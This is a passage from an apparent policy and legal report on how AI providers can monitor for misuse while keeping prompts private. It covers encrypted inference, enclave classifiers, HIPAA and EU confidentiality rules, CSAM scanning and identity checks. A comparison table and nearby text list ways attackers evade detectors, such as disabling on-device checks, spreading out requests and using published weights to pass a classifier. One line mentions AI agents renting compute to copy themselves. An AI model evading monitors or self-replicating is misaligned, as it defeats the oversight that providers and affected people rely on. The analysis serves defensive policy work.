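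The software is improving quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a prompt of the same length in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The two papers used different methods for the encrypted calculation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of better software. The 94.5 seconds is still about 3,000 times the unencrypted figure.

After reading the prompt, the model has to write its answer one token at a time. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) reduced the time per token to just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, a 300-token discharge letter would take about eight hours. The hospital might accept such a delay for a risk score that it calculates overnight, a kind of use Jayashankar and colleagues suggest, but its doctors could not draft letters this way.

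With FHE, the provider can still see the size of the prompt, the number of tokens in the answer and which model the client is using. A long session at 3 a.m. might therefore look unusual, but the provider could not read the text to tell whether it was an attack or someone working a night shift.

### Encryption as a safeguard

A hospital that asks for encrypted inference is asking for something the GDPR encourages. Article 32 lists encryption among the measures that controllers and processors should use where appropriate. Article 25 requires controllers to design data protection into their systems, and gives pseudonymisation as an example. Under Article 34, a controller whose data are stolen may not have to tell the people affected if encryption makes the data unintelligible to the thief.

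However, a provider that cannot read prompts cannot review them, which makes it harder to catch attackers and to meet the AI Act's duty on providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, so a regulator is unlikely to demand encryption so slow that a model takes eight hours to write a discharge letter. A regulator could more realistically demand enclaves. If a classifier inside an enclave is as good at catching attackers as staff with access to logs, the provider will find it harder to show that human access is necessary.

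*Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers both homomorphic encryption and enclaves. It applies the UK's version of the GDPR and is meant for organisations that use large sets of personal data, in areas such as health care and finance. *Privacy enhancing technologies*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the ICO distinguishes between homomorphic encryption, which hides the data, and enclaves, which control access to them. According to another law firm's summary, Ropes & Gray's *ICO issues new guidance on privacy enhancing technologies*, such tools can help with purpose limitation, data minimisation, security and storage limitation. Organisations can also combine them, for example by protecting the input with an enclave and adding noise to the output statistics.

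According to the ICO, organisations that use these technologies must still comply with the rest of data protection law, including the requirement that processing be lawful, fair and transparent. As with customer-held logs, a provider that runs its own detector inside an enclave may still be a controller, and it needs an exception under Article 9 to search the hospital's letters.

### Three places to put a detector

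A provider that wants both private prompts and some protection against misuse can check the text on the user's device, inside an enclave, or in encrypted form.

| | On the user's device | Inside an enclave | On encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Threats to a cooperative user, and accidents | Misuse within a conversation, and longer patterns if the enclave keeps records | Misuse in a short prompt |
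| What the provider learns | Nothing, unless the user reports it | Whatever the approved software releases | The prompt's length, and the result only if the client shares it |
| How an attacker might evade it | Switch it off or alter it | Spread out the requests, or attack the hardware | Withhold or falsify the result |
| Computing cost | Small, and on the user's device | That of an ordinary classifier, plus special hardware | About 15 seconds of an H100 per 128 tokens |

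Meta is testing Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that downloads a small model to the user's device to check messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. If a message looks like a scam, only the user sees a warning. The phone sends Meta no message text unless the user reports it. Meta does receive approximate totals of warnings and responses, after an enclave adds noise and suppresses small groups.

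Scam Alert works because the person who controls the phone is the likely victim and wants the warning. An AI provider, by contrast, is looking for misuse by the person who controls the device, who could switch the check off, alter the app or send requests without it. Meta publishes the model's weights so that researchers can verify that it looks only for scams. That reassures honest users, but an attacker could use the same weights to rewrite a message until it passes the check.

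The software firm could still run a check on its developers' computers to stop them from pasting customer records into prompts, but this check would not stop the attacker with the stolen login, who works from another computer.

A classifier inside an enclave is harder to avoid, because every request has to pass through it. It reads the full text and can block an answer at once. It works on unencrypted data inside the enclave, so it avoids the enormous overhead of FHE, although neither Meta's nor Google's paper gives a figure for the enclave's own overhead. The classifier can alert the provider to misuse by releasing only a safety signal.

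The main limitation is that the deployed systems have no memory of earlier requests, although an enclave could have one. The system that counts Scam Alert warnings saves encrypted partial totals, which only an enclave running the same approved software can decrypt. A provider could use this approach to keep a misuse score for each account over 30 days without letting any employee read the scores or the text. It would have to give up some of the anonymity that Google and Meta offer, because the enclave would need to link requests from the same account, but a provider that sells to businesses usually knows which customer sent a request anyway.

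Users would then have to trust whoever chooses what the classifier looks for. The provider could replace a model that detects break-ins with one that detects criticism of a government, and release a signal for each match. Attestation would reveal the replacement, but if the provider kept the classifier private, as Meta does with its models, outsiders could not tell what the new one detected. Publishing the classifier would solve that problem but also help attackers, as it does with Scam Alert. Giving a few independent auditors access to it would be a reasonable compromise.

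Running a classifier on encrypted data avoids the need to trust a chip or its maker. It also takes less computation than running a whole language model, because a classifier can be small and doesn't have to generate text. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a 2018 language model often used for classification, on 128 encrypted tokens in 15 seconds with one H100 processor. At that speed, a provider with 10 million prompts a day would need about 1,700 H100s to check only the first 100 words or so of each prompt. Without encryption, one processor could do the same work in less than a day, based on the 0.007 seconds that Jayashankar et al. measured.

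A more basic problem than speed is that the result comes out encrypted, and only the client can decrypt it. If the client is the attacker, the provider learns nothing. The provider could ask the client to decrypt the result and return it with a mathematical proof that it did so correctly, which would add computation, or it could require another party's help to decrypt it. The provider could also use the result while it is still encrypted. If the classifier produced 0 for a dangerous prompt and 1 for a safe one, the provider could multiply the model's output by that number, and the attacker would decrypt only zeros. That would block the request without telling the provider who made it. In practice, the classifier would produce approximate scores, and converting them to 0 or 1 would require more encrypted computation.

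An enclave is therefore the only one of these places where a provider could realistically detect an uncooperative attacker today. The provider would still have to act on a signal without seeing the text, and a wrongly flagged doctor would have to disclose the prompt to prove the mistake.

### Whether an enclave protects data sent abroad

The hospital's provider is American, so the hospital may also have to consider what American authorities could obtain. Recommendations 01/2020 (EDPB, 2021) examines technical measures for data sent to countries whose authorities have wider powers of access than EU law would accept. The EDPB considers encryption effective for a backup if it is strong enough and the keys stay with the exporter, or with a body the exporter trusts in a place with adequate protection.

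Use case 6 in the same document concerns cloud companies and other processors that need unencrypted data to do their work. The EDPB could not think of any effective technical measure for this case. Encrypting the data in transit and at rest is not enough if the recipient has the keys, because the authorities can order the recipient to use them. An ordinary AI service falls into this category, since the model needs the prompt unencrypted.

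Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data* called the EDPB's views strict when the draft appeared in 2020. A response published on LexBlog objected that companies could read the draft as ruling out such cloud services, and asked for an approach based on how likely authorities were to seek the data. The EDPB kept use case 6 in the final version, but accepted that future technology might let a cloud company do its work without access to the data in the clear.

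FHE is the clearest example of such technology. The hospital would keep the only key, and the provider could give the authorities only encrypted numbers. This closely resembles the backup that the EDPB accepts, except that the provider also computes on the data.

The case for an enclave is weaker but still reasonable. The provider's staff cannot read the prompts, and the enclave discards them after answering, so an ordinary order for stored records would produce nothing. If an authority made the provider install software that copied prompts, the new version would have a different hash. The hospital's computers would not connect to it unless the provider put that version in the public log, where researchers could find it.

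However, the data are unencrypted inside a machine that the provider owns, and the enclave holds a key to them, so the hospital lacks the sole control of the keys that it would have with an encrypted backup. The protection also depends on the companies that make the chips. Meta's security analysis excludes attacks that need the cooperation of its hardware suppliers. That limit is sensible when the threat is a dishonest employee, but the EDPB is concerned with governments, which can order companies to cooperate. Apple's use of two independent vendors makes a secret attack harder, but Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American, so one government could in principle give orders to all of them.

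At least one respondent to the 2020 consultation asked the EDPB to add a use case on enclaves, but the final version doesn't contain one. Until a regulator or court decides the point, a hospital can reasonably say that an enclave lowers the risk of foreign access, but it would be unwise to rely on the enclave alone as an answer to use case 6.

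## Confidentiality rules for health, finance, children, lawyers and communications

An enclave hides prompts from everyone at the provider, which is more than most professional confidentiality rules require. Those rules only limit which people may see certain information. A provider can still find them harder to satisfy than the GDPR, under which it can argue that it had a good reason to read a flagged conversation and read as little as possible. If the wrong person reads a lawyer's file, the lawyer may have broken a duty of secrecy however good the reason was, and deleting the file afterwards doesn't undo that.

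Rules of this kind explain why Anthropic's regulated customers objected to the reviewer and not, as Help Net Security points out, to review itself.

When a provider's detector flags a conversation, whether the provider may keep it or let an employee read it depends on whose confidential information it contains.

### Health records

What an AI provider may do with an Ohio hospital's patient records depends largely on the business associate agreement the two sign under HIPAA. *Uses and disclosures* (2018), a rule of the US Department of Health and Human Services, governs the agreement's terms. The agreement generally can't let the provider do anything with the records that would be unlawful for the hospital, but it may let the provider use them where necessary for its own "proper management and administration" or to meet its legal responsibilities.

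Checking whether someone has stolen a doctor's login clearly fits that exception. Searching for people planning break-ins elsewhere is less certain to fit, because the rule doesn't define "proper management". The provider can argue that any well-run online service keeps criminals out. Anthropic seems to accept some version of this argument, since it offers HIPAA contracts for the models under its 30-day rule, according to its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. HIPAA therefore doesn't appear to require zero retention, but the contract reflects only what Anthropic's lawyers are comfortable with, and HHS could take a narrower view.

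HIPAA also limits how much of the conversation an employee may read. Hospitals and their business associates must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum information necessary for the purpose, according to the copy of the rules in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. HHS's *Minimum Necessary* explains that, for a hospital, this means limiting access to staff whose roles require it. The provider's contract must match the hospital's own minimum-necessary policies, according to HHS's *Are business associates required to restrict their uses and disclosures*. A reviewer should therefore probably start with the passage that triggered the flag and open the whole letter only if that isn't enough. These rules don't require the reviewer to be a hospital employee.

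The provider may show the letter to an outside investigator if the contract allows it and the investigator promises to keep it confidential and report any breach. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the records if feasible, which could end a two-year archive of flagged conversations early.

HHS treats a cloud company as a business associate under HIPAA even if it stores only encrypted health records and doesn't hold the key. HHS also warns that blocking a customer's access to its own records can be an impermissible use of them, so a provider that stores a hospital's letters should be careful about locking the whole account when something in it is flagged.

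The French hospital faces a stricter rule. Under Article 226-13 of the French Criminal Code, a professional who reveals a secret risks a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. French law allows hospitals to store records with certified hosts. But an employee of the provider who opens a patient's letter to look for a hacker plays no part in the patient's care, and it is hard to see which exception would cover reading it.

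### Banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets a bank give customers' financial details to a service provider, which may generally use them only for the purpose that justified the sharing. Preventing fraud and unauthorised transactions is one such purpose. If a conversation is flagged because someone may have stolen a bank employee's login, the provider can plausibly keep and read it. The argument for doing so is weaker if the conversation is flagged over a biological weapon and includes a mortgage application.

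The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires lenders and other financial firms that aren't banks to monitor and log what authorised users do and to detect unauthorised access to customer information.

Other banking rules are stricter about who may read a document. A bank examiner's report is confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator even when the bank has a copy. The Federal Reserve lets a bank share it with a technology company that needs it to provide a service, but only if the company agrees in writing to use it for nothing else. Searching the report for people who might attack the company's other customers appears to be a different use. Banks must also keep secret the reports they file with the Treasury about suspected money laundering, including the fact that a report exists. Contractors can help a bank prepare one, but an AI company's security reviewer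 who opens a draft isn't helping to prepare it.

A bank also has to satisfy its examiners that it controls its suppliers. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk was one of the groups that helped design Anthropic's customer-held logs, and eight of its members worked on this requirement with the company. According to Help Net Security, the center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

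Under the resulting design, flags go to the bank, which needs staff to review them. A large bank already has a security team on duty at night, but a credit union with 40 employees may not. The credit union might have welcomed help from Anthropic's reviewers with the conversations that its rules let them see.

### Children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know a user is under 13. It clearly covers a homework tutor built on an AI model, but mostly doesn't cover a general chatbot for adults until the company learns that a user is under 13.

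The Federal Trade Commission amended its rule under the Act in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now expressly forbids keeping a child's information indefinitely, a practice the Commission had already objected to in the Alexa case. A company must also publish a written retention policy in its online privacy notice, explaining why it collects the information, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it.

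The tutor's provider can keep a flagged conversation if the policy names safety review as a purpose and sets a time limit. "As long as necessary for security" would not count as a time limit. A trained employee of the provider may read the conversation, but the rule requires the provider to keep the information secure and to get written assurances from other companies that receive it. A parent also has a right to see what the provider has collected from the child, including the flagged conversation, and to have it deleted.

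### Lawyers

American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information, under an American Bar Association model rule that most states have adopted in some form. The Illinois ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, has applied this duty to AI tools, and its guidance specifically covers logs kept to detect abuse.

Lawyers may not realise that these logs exist. The guidance warns that providers often keep them for 30 days even when the model itself is set to zero retention, and that human moderators may read them. Some providers let approved accounts switch the logs off, and the Illinois ARDC considers tools set up this way "generally more appropriate" for sensitive information. A lawyer who uses an application built on another company's model can't change the setting, because the application's developer controls it.

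This advice is about choosing a tool, so an Illinois lawyer could still use a monitored one to research a point of law without naming a client. For a client's confession, the guidance points towards a service with the misuse logs disabled. Disabling the logs probably reduces safety only a little if providers do it only for law firms they have checked. The reduction would be larger if the developer of a legal application could extend the setting to anyone who signed up.

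German law is less flexible. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code lets lawyers and doctors disclose secrets to an outside service company only as far as necessary to use its services, and they must bind the company to secrecy. A German court could reasonably doubt that an AI provider's staff need to read flagged text, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer eligible customers a service in which staff don't read it. A provider might still argue that its misuse review is a necessary part of the service.

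### When an AI assistant carries communications

Article 5(1) of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive goes further than any of these rules. It requires member states to ban anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without those users' consent. A company can't justify interception by arguing that its own interests outweigh theirs. The main exceptions are for the technical storage needed to deliver a message and for laws that restrict secrecy for purposes such as fighting crime.

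The Directive's secrecy rule covers publicly available communications services. Since 21 December 2020 these have included messaging apps, web-based email and internet calls, because a 2018 EU telecoms law widened the definition. Under that law, an interpersonal communications service carries information between a limited number of persons, who choose the recipients. A doctor typing to a model is the only person in the conversation, so an ordinary AI assistant probably falls outside the definition, and the GDPR would then govern the provider's search for misuse. Even if the provider counted as a second person, because it is a legal person and receives what the doctor types, it would be a party to the conversation, and Article 5(1) is aimed at outsiders.

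The answer changes when people use the assistant to talk to each other. If five developers and a model discuss a bug in a group chat, the provider is carrying messages between people. The service then falls outside the definition only if the chat is a minor feature tied to another service.

An assistant can also work inside a communications service, as Meta's does when it summarises unread WhatsApp messages. The user who asks for the summary has agreed to it, and people can normally show others the messages they receive. A misuse detector the messaging company runs for its own purposes is harder to justify, since nobody in the conversation asked for it. In a 2006 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party accepted virus and spam filtering as part of keeping an email service secure, but thought searching messages for particular content required the users' consent.

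Article 5(3) applies more broadly, to any company that reads information stored on a user's device. It requires consent unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. An optional warning like Meta's Scam Alert can easily meet this condition, but it would be harder to meet for a compulsory detector that reported to the provider.

### The exemption for child abuse images

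Scanning messages for child sexual abuse is the clearest case of a safety control whose legality depended on an express exception. Messaging companies typically compare a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images, and some also use classifiers to look for grooming in text. Until December 2020, the GDPR was the only EU data protection law that governed this. A wider definition of communications services then took effect and brought the same scanning under the ePrivacy Directive, which did not allow it without an express exception.

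Regulation 2021/1232 fixed this temporarily by suspending the relevant articles of the Directive for voluntary scanning. Lawmakers later extended it to 3 April 2026. Talks on a further two-year extension failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The Council had accepted the Commission's proposal without changes, but members of the European Parliament insisted on changing its scope, and the exemption expired.

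Heise's *Chat control* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies were "no longer permitted to proactively detect" child sexual abuse material in private communications without a legal basis. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued anyway, promising in a joint statement, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (Microsoft, 2026), to "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. Tar (2026) reports in *As platforms escape EU legal limbo over CSAM rules, uncertainty still lurks* that companies took different approaches to compliance during the legal gap, so others may have been more cautious.

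*‘Irresponsible failure’*, a press report carried by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, describes a dilemma in which the companies could no longer scan lawfully but were still responsible for removing illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The dilemma is real but milder than it sounds, because the Act doesn't require companies to search everything they carry, and a host generally becomes liable only when it learns of the content.

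Reports relating to the EU fell by about 58% during the first gap, which began in December 2020, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for these reports. *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, by the American child safety charity Thorn, says that many companies kept scanning during that gap and accepted the legal risk, while others stopped. The fall in reports does not directly measure the amount of abuse, but it suggests that legal doubt alone stopped much of the scanning. The 2026 gap may have done less damage if the four companies did as they promised.

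The exemption narrowly came back in July. On 9 July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the new text, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). But rejection at second reading requires a majority of all members, 361 of 720, so the text survived. Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain outside the scheme, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) points out. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 23 July.

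The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), applies until 3 April 2028 and attaches strict conditions to the scanning:

- Companies must carry out an impact assessment and consult their data protection regulator before using a detection technology, with a short grace period for tools already in use.
- They may report a match with a known image automatically, but a person must confirm suspected grooming or a previously unknown image first.
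- They must delete data at once if they find nothing suspicious, and within 12 months of a detection at the latest.
- They must publish their error rates every year and give users a way to complain.
- Software that scans text may look for patterns of abuse but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content".

The condition on text would be hard to meet with a language model as the detector, because the model classifies a message by interpreting it. A company would have to argue that a model that outputs only a grooming score deduces nothing else, which is debatable.

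The exemption lifts the ePrivacy ban but provides no legal basis under the GDPR, so a company needs to find one separately. It leaves national rules on professional secrecy intact, including those for doctors and lawyers. It covers only child sexual abuse, so a messaging company that wanted to search private messages for signs of a planned break-in would need another exception, for instance in national law.

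### The American duty to report

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC and preserve the contents of the report for a year. The provider has no duty to look for such material. OpenAI considers itself and other frontier model providers bound by the reporting duty, which explains why its zero data retention (ZDR) promise has an exception for flagged images. A contract can't override the duty. HIPAA doesn't prevent the report either, because a business associate may disclose records when the law requires it.

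Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, whose searches could need a warrant. Human review can also affect whether the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator had needed one to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known images but no Google employee had viewed. A report is therefore more useful to the police if a human reviewer at the provider has looked at the image, even though banks and law firms want to keep such reviewers out.

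The duty to report depends on what the provider knows. A provider that computes only on encrypted data never learns what an image shows, so it has nothing to report.

The rules are simpler for an AI assistant in Europe than for a messaging app. If the assistant falls outside the ePrivacy definition, its provider can rely on the GDPR alone to scan an image that a user in France uploads, and could do so throughout the gap in 2026. A messaging company had no legal cover for the same scan during that gap, which lasted almost four months.

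### Which rules block the control

| Information | May the provider keep a flagged conversation? | May its staff read it? | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio hospital's records | Yes, within the contract | Yes, the minimum necessary | Allows it on conditions |
| Bank customers' details | Yes, to prevent fraud | Yes, for the same purpose | Allows some of it |
| Bank supervisory information | Only to serve the bank | Rarely | Moves review to the bank |
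| Young children's data | Yes, up to a stated time limit | Yes | Limits retention |
| Lawyers' files | Illinois advises against it for sensitive files | Germany allows only what the service needs | Moves review to the law firm |
| Private messages in the EU | Only with consent or an exception | Only with consent or an exception | Blocks it by default |

A bank or law firm can ask the provider to run a detector as part of the service and have its own staff read whatever the detector flags. The provider is then searching on the customer's behalf, and no outsider sees the text. This doesn't work for a messaging company, because the automated scan counts as interception no matter who reads the result. The company could ask its users for consent, but everyone in the conversation would have to agree, and anyone planning a crime would refuse.

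## Checking who the customer is

Providers that may not read their customers' conversations can still choose whom to sell to. A know-your-customer (KYC) check can combine four separate acts, which need different data:

- Identifying customers means asking who they are. A name, an email address and a billing address are enough, but customers can lie.
- Verifying an identity means testing the answer against evidence, such as a company register, a passport, or a selfie that matches the passport photo.
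- Verifying an attribute means confirming one fact, such as that someone is over 18, lives in France or is a registered doctor. It doesn't always require a name.
- Watching conduct means checking whether customers later behave as expected. It requires payment records, network addresses and sometimes prompts.

Asking for a name would not stop the attacker with two false accounts and a stolen login. Verifying identities might close the false accounts, unless the attacker can forge documents or pay someone to lend theirs. Checking that users are over 18 would not help, because the attacker is an adult. Only monitoring how the account is used could expose the stolen login.

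### Checks by cloud companies

Some of the most detailed proposals are for companies that rent out computing power, not for those that sell access to finished models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government make these companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable models. The companies would also keep records, report customers who match a government profile of high risk, and turn some of them away. At the time, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no American cloud company had to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim also mention AI agents that try to rent computers to copy themselves. Checking that each account belongs to a legal entity could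 stop them.

The scheme would apply above a threshold number of computing operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's operations from an invoice. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. An NVIDIA H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A customer would need roughly 70 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, or 25,000 chips for nearly four months, and very few customers rent that much.

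Egan and Heim argue that controlling access this way requires no privacy trade-off, because cloud companies already have the usage figures. This argument is weaker for the rest of the scheme, since a company has to collect new information to find out who owns a customer. Egan and Heim also want cloud companies to work together to stop customers from splitting a training run across several of them, which probably means sharing customer data, including some about customers' owners and staff.

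*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a cloud company could probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size from billing records and technical measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. Training on this scale is hard to disguise because thousands of chips work at full speed for weeks and constantly exchange data. The company would need deeper access to find out what data the customer used to train the model.

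None of this helps much against misuse of a finished model. The attacker's 60 requests might cost a few dollars, and the invoice would look like any other developer's. Egan and Heim left the use of finished models out of their scheme.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar rule in January 2024 through its Bureau of Industry and Security. According to National Law Review, the rule was meant to make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run customer identification programmes, let the Department restrict access for certain foreigners or countries, and make the companies report foreigners who train large models that could help in cyberattacks. Companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses, verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, and keep the records for two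 years after an account closed.

The proposed rule covered services on which customers run software they choose. It probably would not have covered a hospital or an attacker that only sends prompts to someone else's model.

The comment period for the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ended in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025.

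### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

AI providers have meanwhile introduced their own checks. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves in return for access to advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and some products require both. For the business check, the customer supplies its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and official documents. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. A customer that fails verification keeps its existing access.

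Anthropic followed in April 2026 with identity checks for some consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers only in general terms. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Individuals need a physical ID and a phone camera. Someone verifying an organisation also needs its name, address and registration number.

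Anthropic uses a vendor called Persona Identities, which collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images and says it will not train models on them. OpenAI's help page does not name a vendor, but the thread *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI, or get registered* on its developer forum shows that it has used Persona too.

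Neither help page gives a retention period for the documents. Anthropic states that it sets the period itself, as controller, and refers users to its privacy policy for details. A provider that wants to keep banned customers out has a reason to keep some record after the check. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. To enforce that limit, it or its vendor must be able to recognise a person who tries again. They might do this with a stored document number, hash or face measurement, which deleting the passport photo would not erase.

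Persona's role is also slightly unclear. One version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes Persona as working on Anthropic's behalf and under its instructions, which would make it a processor. The other version lets Anthropic's partners use the data to provide and support verification and fraud prevention. If this includes improving fraud detection for other clients, Persona is probably a controller for that part and needs its own legal basis.

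### Why a bank has an easier case

A European bank has a simple legal basis for copying a customer's passport. Anti-money-laundering law requires it to verify who the customer is and generally to keep the evidence for five years after the customer leaves.

AI providers have no equivalent duty. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't mention customers' identities, and the voluntary Code of Practice mentions limiting access to vetted users only as an example of a safety measure. Finalising the American cloud rule would not have changed this, because that rule is not EU or member state law.

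The contract with the customer can justify collecting some data, such as a billing address. But the Court of Justice held in the Meta case that data must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and a model can answer questions without a photograph of the person asking. A provider will usually have to rely on legitimate interests to collect the documents and selfies, and show that it needs them.

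How much information the provider needs depends on the customer and on what the customer wants to do. The hospital appears in public registers, so the provider could confirm its registration number, write to its official address and ask who is authorised to open an account. That is probably enough if the hospital only wants to draft discharge letters. Under Anthropic's procedure, an IT manager would also have to show a passport so that colleagues could use the model. The passport proves who the manager is, which protects against an impostor, but the provider should be able to explain why a letter to the hospital would not give the same protection.

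A full check is much easier to justify when an unknown customer wants a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The harm could be serious, the customer may have no public record, and a prepaid card and a new email address prove very little about who they are. The provider can also point to banned attackers who came back under new names. Selective checks are therefore easier to defend than requiring a passport from everyone, as long as the provider can explain what triggers them.

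Under the one-person rule, a consultant who sets up accounts for three small clients can verify only the first. OpenAI also says nobody can manually override a result, which matters if a wrong refusal has serious consequences for someone.

### Face scans

Under the GDPR, a passport photo becomes biometric data only when software measures the face in a way that allows or confirms the person's identification. Comparing a selfie with a passport photo normally involves this kind of measurement, in which case the provider needs an exception under Article 9. Gadget Review reports that Persona, for example, collects templates of facial geometry.

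Explicit consent is the obvious exception, but people must be free to refuse. It is doubtful that a developer is free to refuse if doing so means losing access to a model needed for work, and more doubtful still for the hospital's IT manager, whose employer wants the account. Offering an alternative would help, such as a video call in which a member of staff compares the face with the document by eye. This would cost more, but no software would measure the face. The exception for substantial public interest requires a law that provides for it, and the lack of such a law also affects misuse logs.

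The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included a new exception for biometric verification where the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means of checking it. The exception could cover face matching done on the person's own phone, with only the result sent out, but not a vendor's database of selfies.

In the United States, Illinois has the most expensive rules. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry. Before collecting a scan, a company must explain in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the scan once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

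People can sue without showing that the company harmed them. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count only once. A provider that negligently scanned 10,000 Illinois customers without a proper release could still owe $10 million. Banks covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act are exempt, but here too a provider that copies a bank's procedure doesn't get the exemption.

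The deadline for destroying a scan depends on how the company defines the scan's purpose. If the purpose is to match a selfie with a passport, the company achieves it within minutes. If the purpose includes recognising banned people who return, the company can argue for keeping the scan much longer, but it must tell people this before scanning them.

### Shared lists of banned customers

Attackers banned by one provider can go to another, so providers have a reason to share the names of those they ban. Article 10 of the GDPR makes this difficult because legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing data about criminal convictions and offences. The processing must be under the control of official authority, or authorised by EU or national law with appropriate safeguards.

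A customer may be banned for something that is only a breach of contract, such as reselling access, but an entry like "tried to break into a hospital's network" describes a crime. In *GC and Others v CNIL*, the Court of Justice held that the rule on criminal-offence data covers information about criminal proceedings even if they don't end in a conviction. It is less clear whether the rule covers a private company's suspicion before any proceedings. Providers could label every entry "breach of terms", but that wouldn't hide the suspected offence if everyone knew that the list contained only hackers.

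National law can authorise organisations to share criminal data. In the Netherlands, the data protection regulator can license them to share warning lists that contain such data, and Dutch banks use a system of this kind against fraudsters. That system has rules on who may be listed, for how long, and how they can object. AI providers could seek similar permission in the Netherlands, but they would need a suitable law in each country where they wanted to share names.

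A list is also more powerful when providers have verified identities, because a passport number lasts for years, while anyone can change an email address. If the attacker had used a developer's stolen passport, that developer could lose access to every provider in the scheme at once.

### The Discord leak

Identity documents are attractive to thieves, and people can't change their face or date of birth after a theft. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer support system through an outside contractor. Discord estimated that they may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

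The contractor that Discord named denied that the hackers had breached its systems. For the users, it made little difference whose system it was.

The appeals process is easy to overlook. A company may delete documents promptly after an automated check, yet keep copies in support messages when the check fails and a person has to review them. Anthropic avoids one copy by having its staff view appeal records on Persona's system, but this concentrates the documents at a vendor that also serves other companies. According to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, some users were already worried about storage when Anthropic introduced its checks.

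### When a regulator wants more checking

Data protection law can also penalise a provider for checking too little. Luka, an American company, makes Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. In the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined Luka €5 million, partly over its age checks and partly over its legal bases and privacy notice.

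Luka said Replika was only for adults, but until February 2023 people could register with a name, an email address and a gender. Replika had no way of blocking users even when they said they were children, and some of its answers were sexually explicit.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found that Luka's lack of age checks breached data minimisation, as well as the duties to take appropriate measures and design data protection into the service. It reasoned that a service for adults doesn't need any child's data, so every conversation with a child involved excessive data. A company can therefore breach the rule against collecting too much data by failing to ask users for more. No common technical standard for age checks existed when Luka argued its case, but the regulator held that this didn't excuse having no checks.

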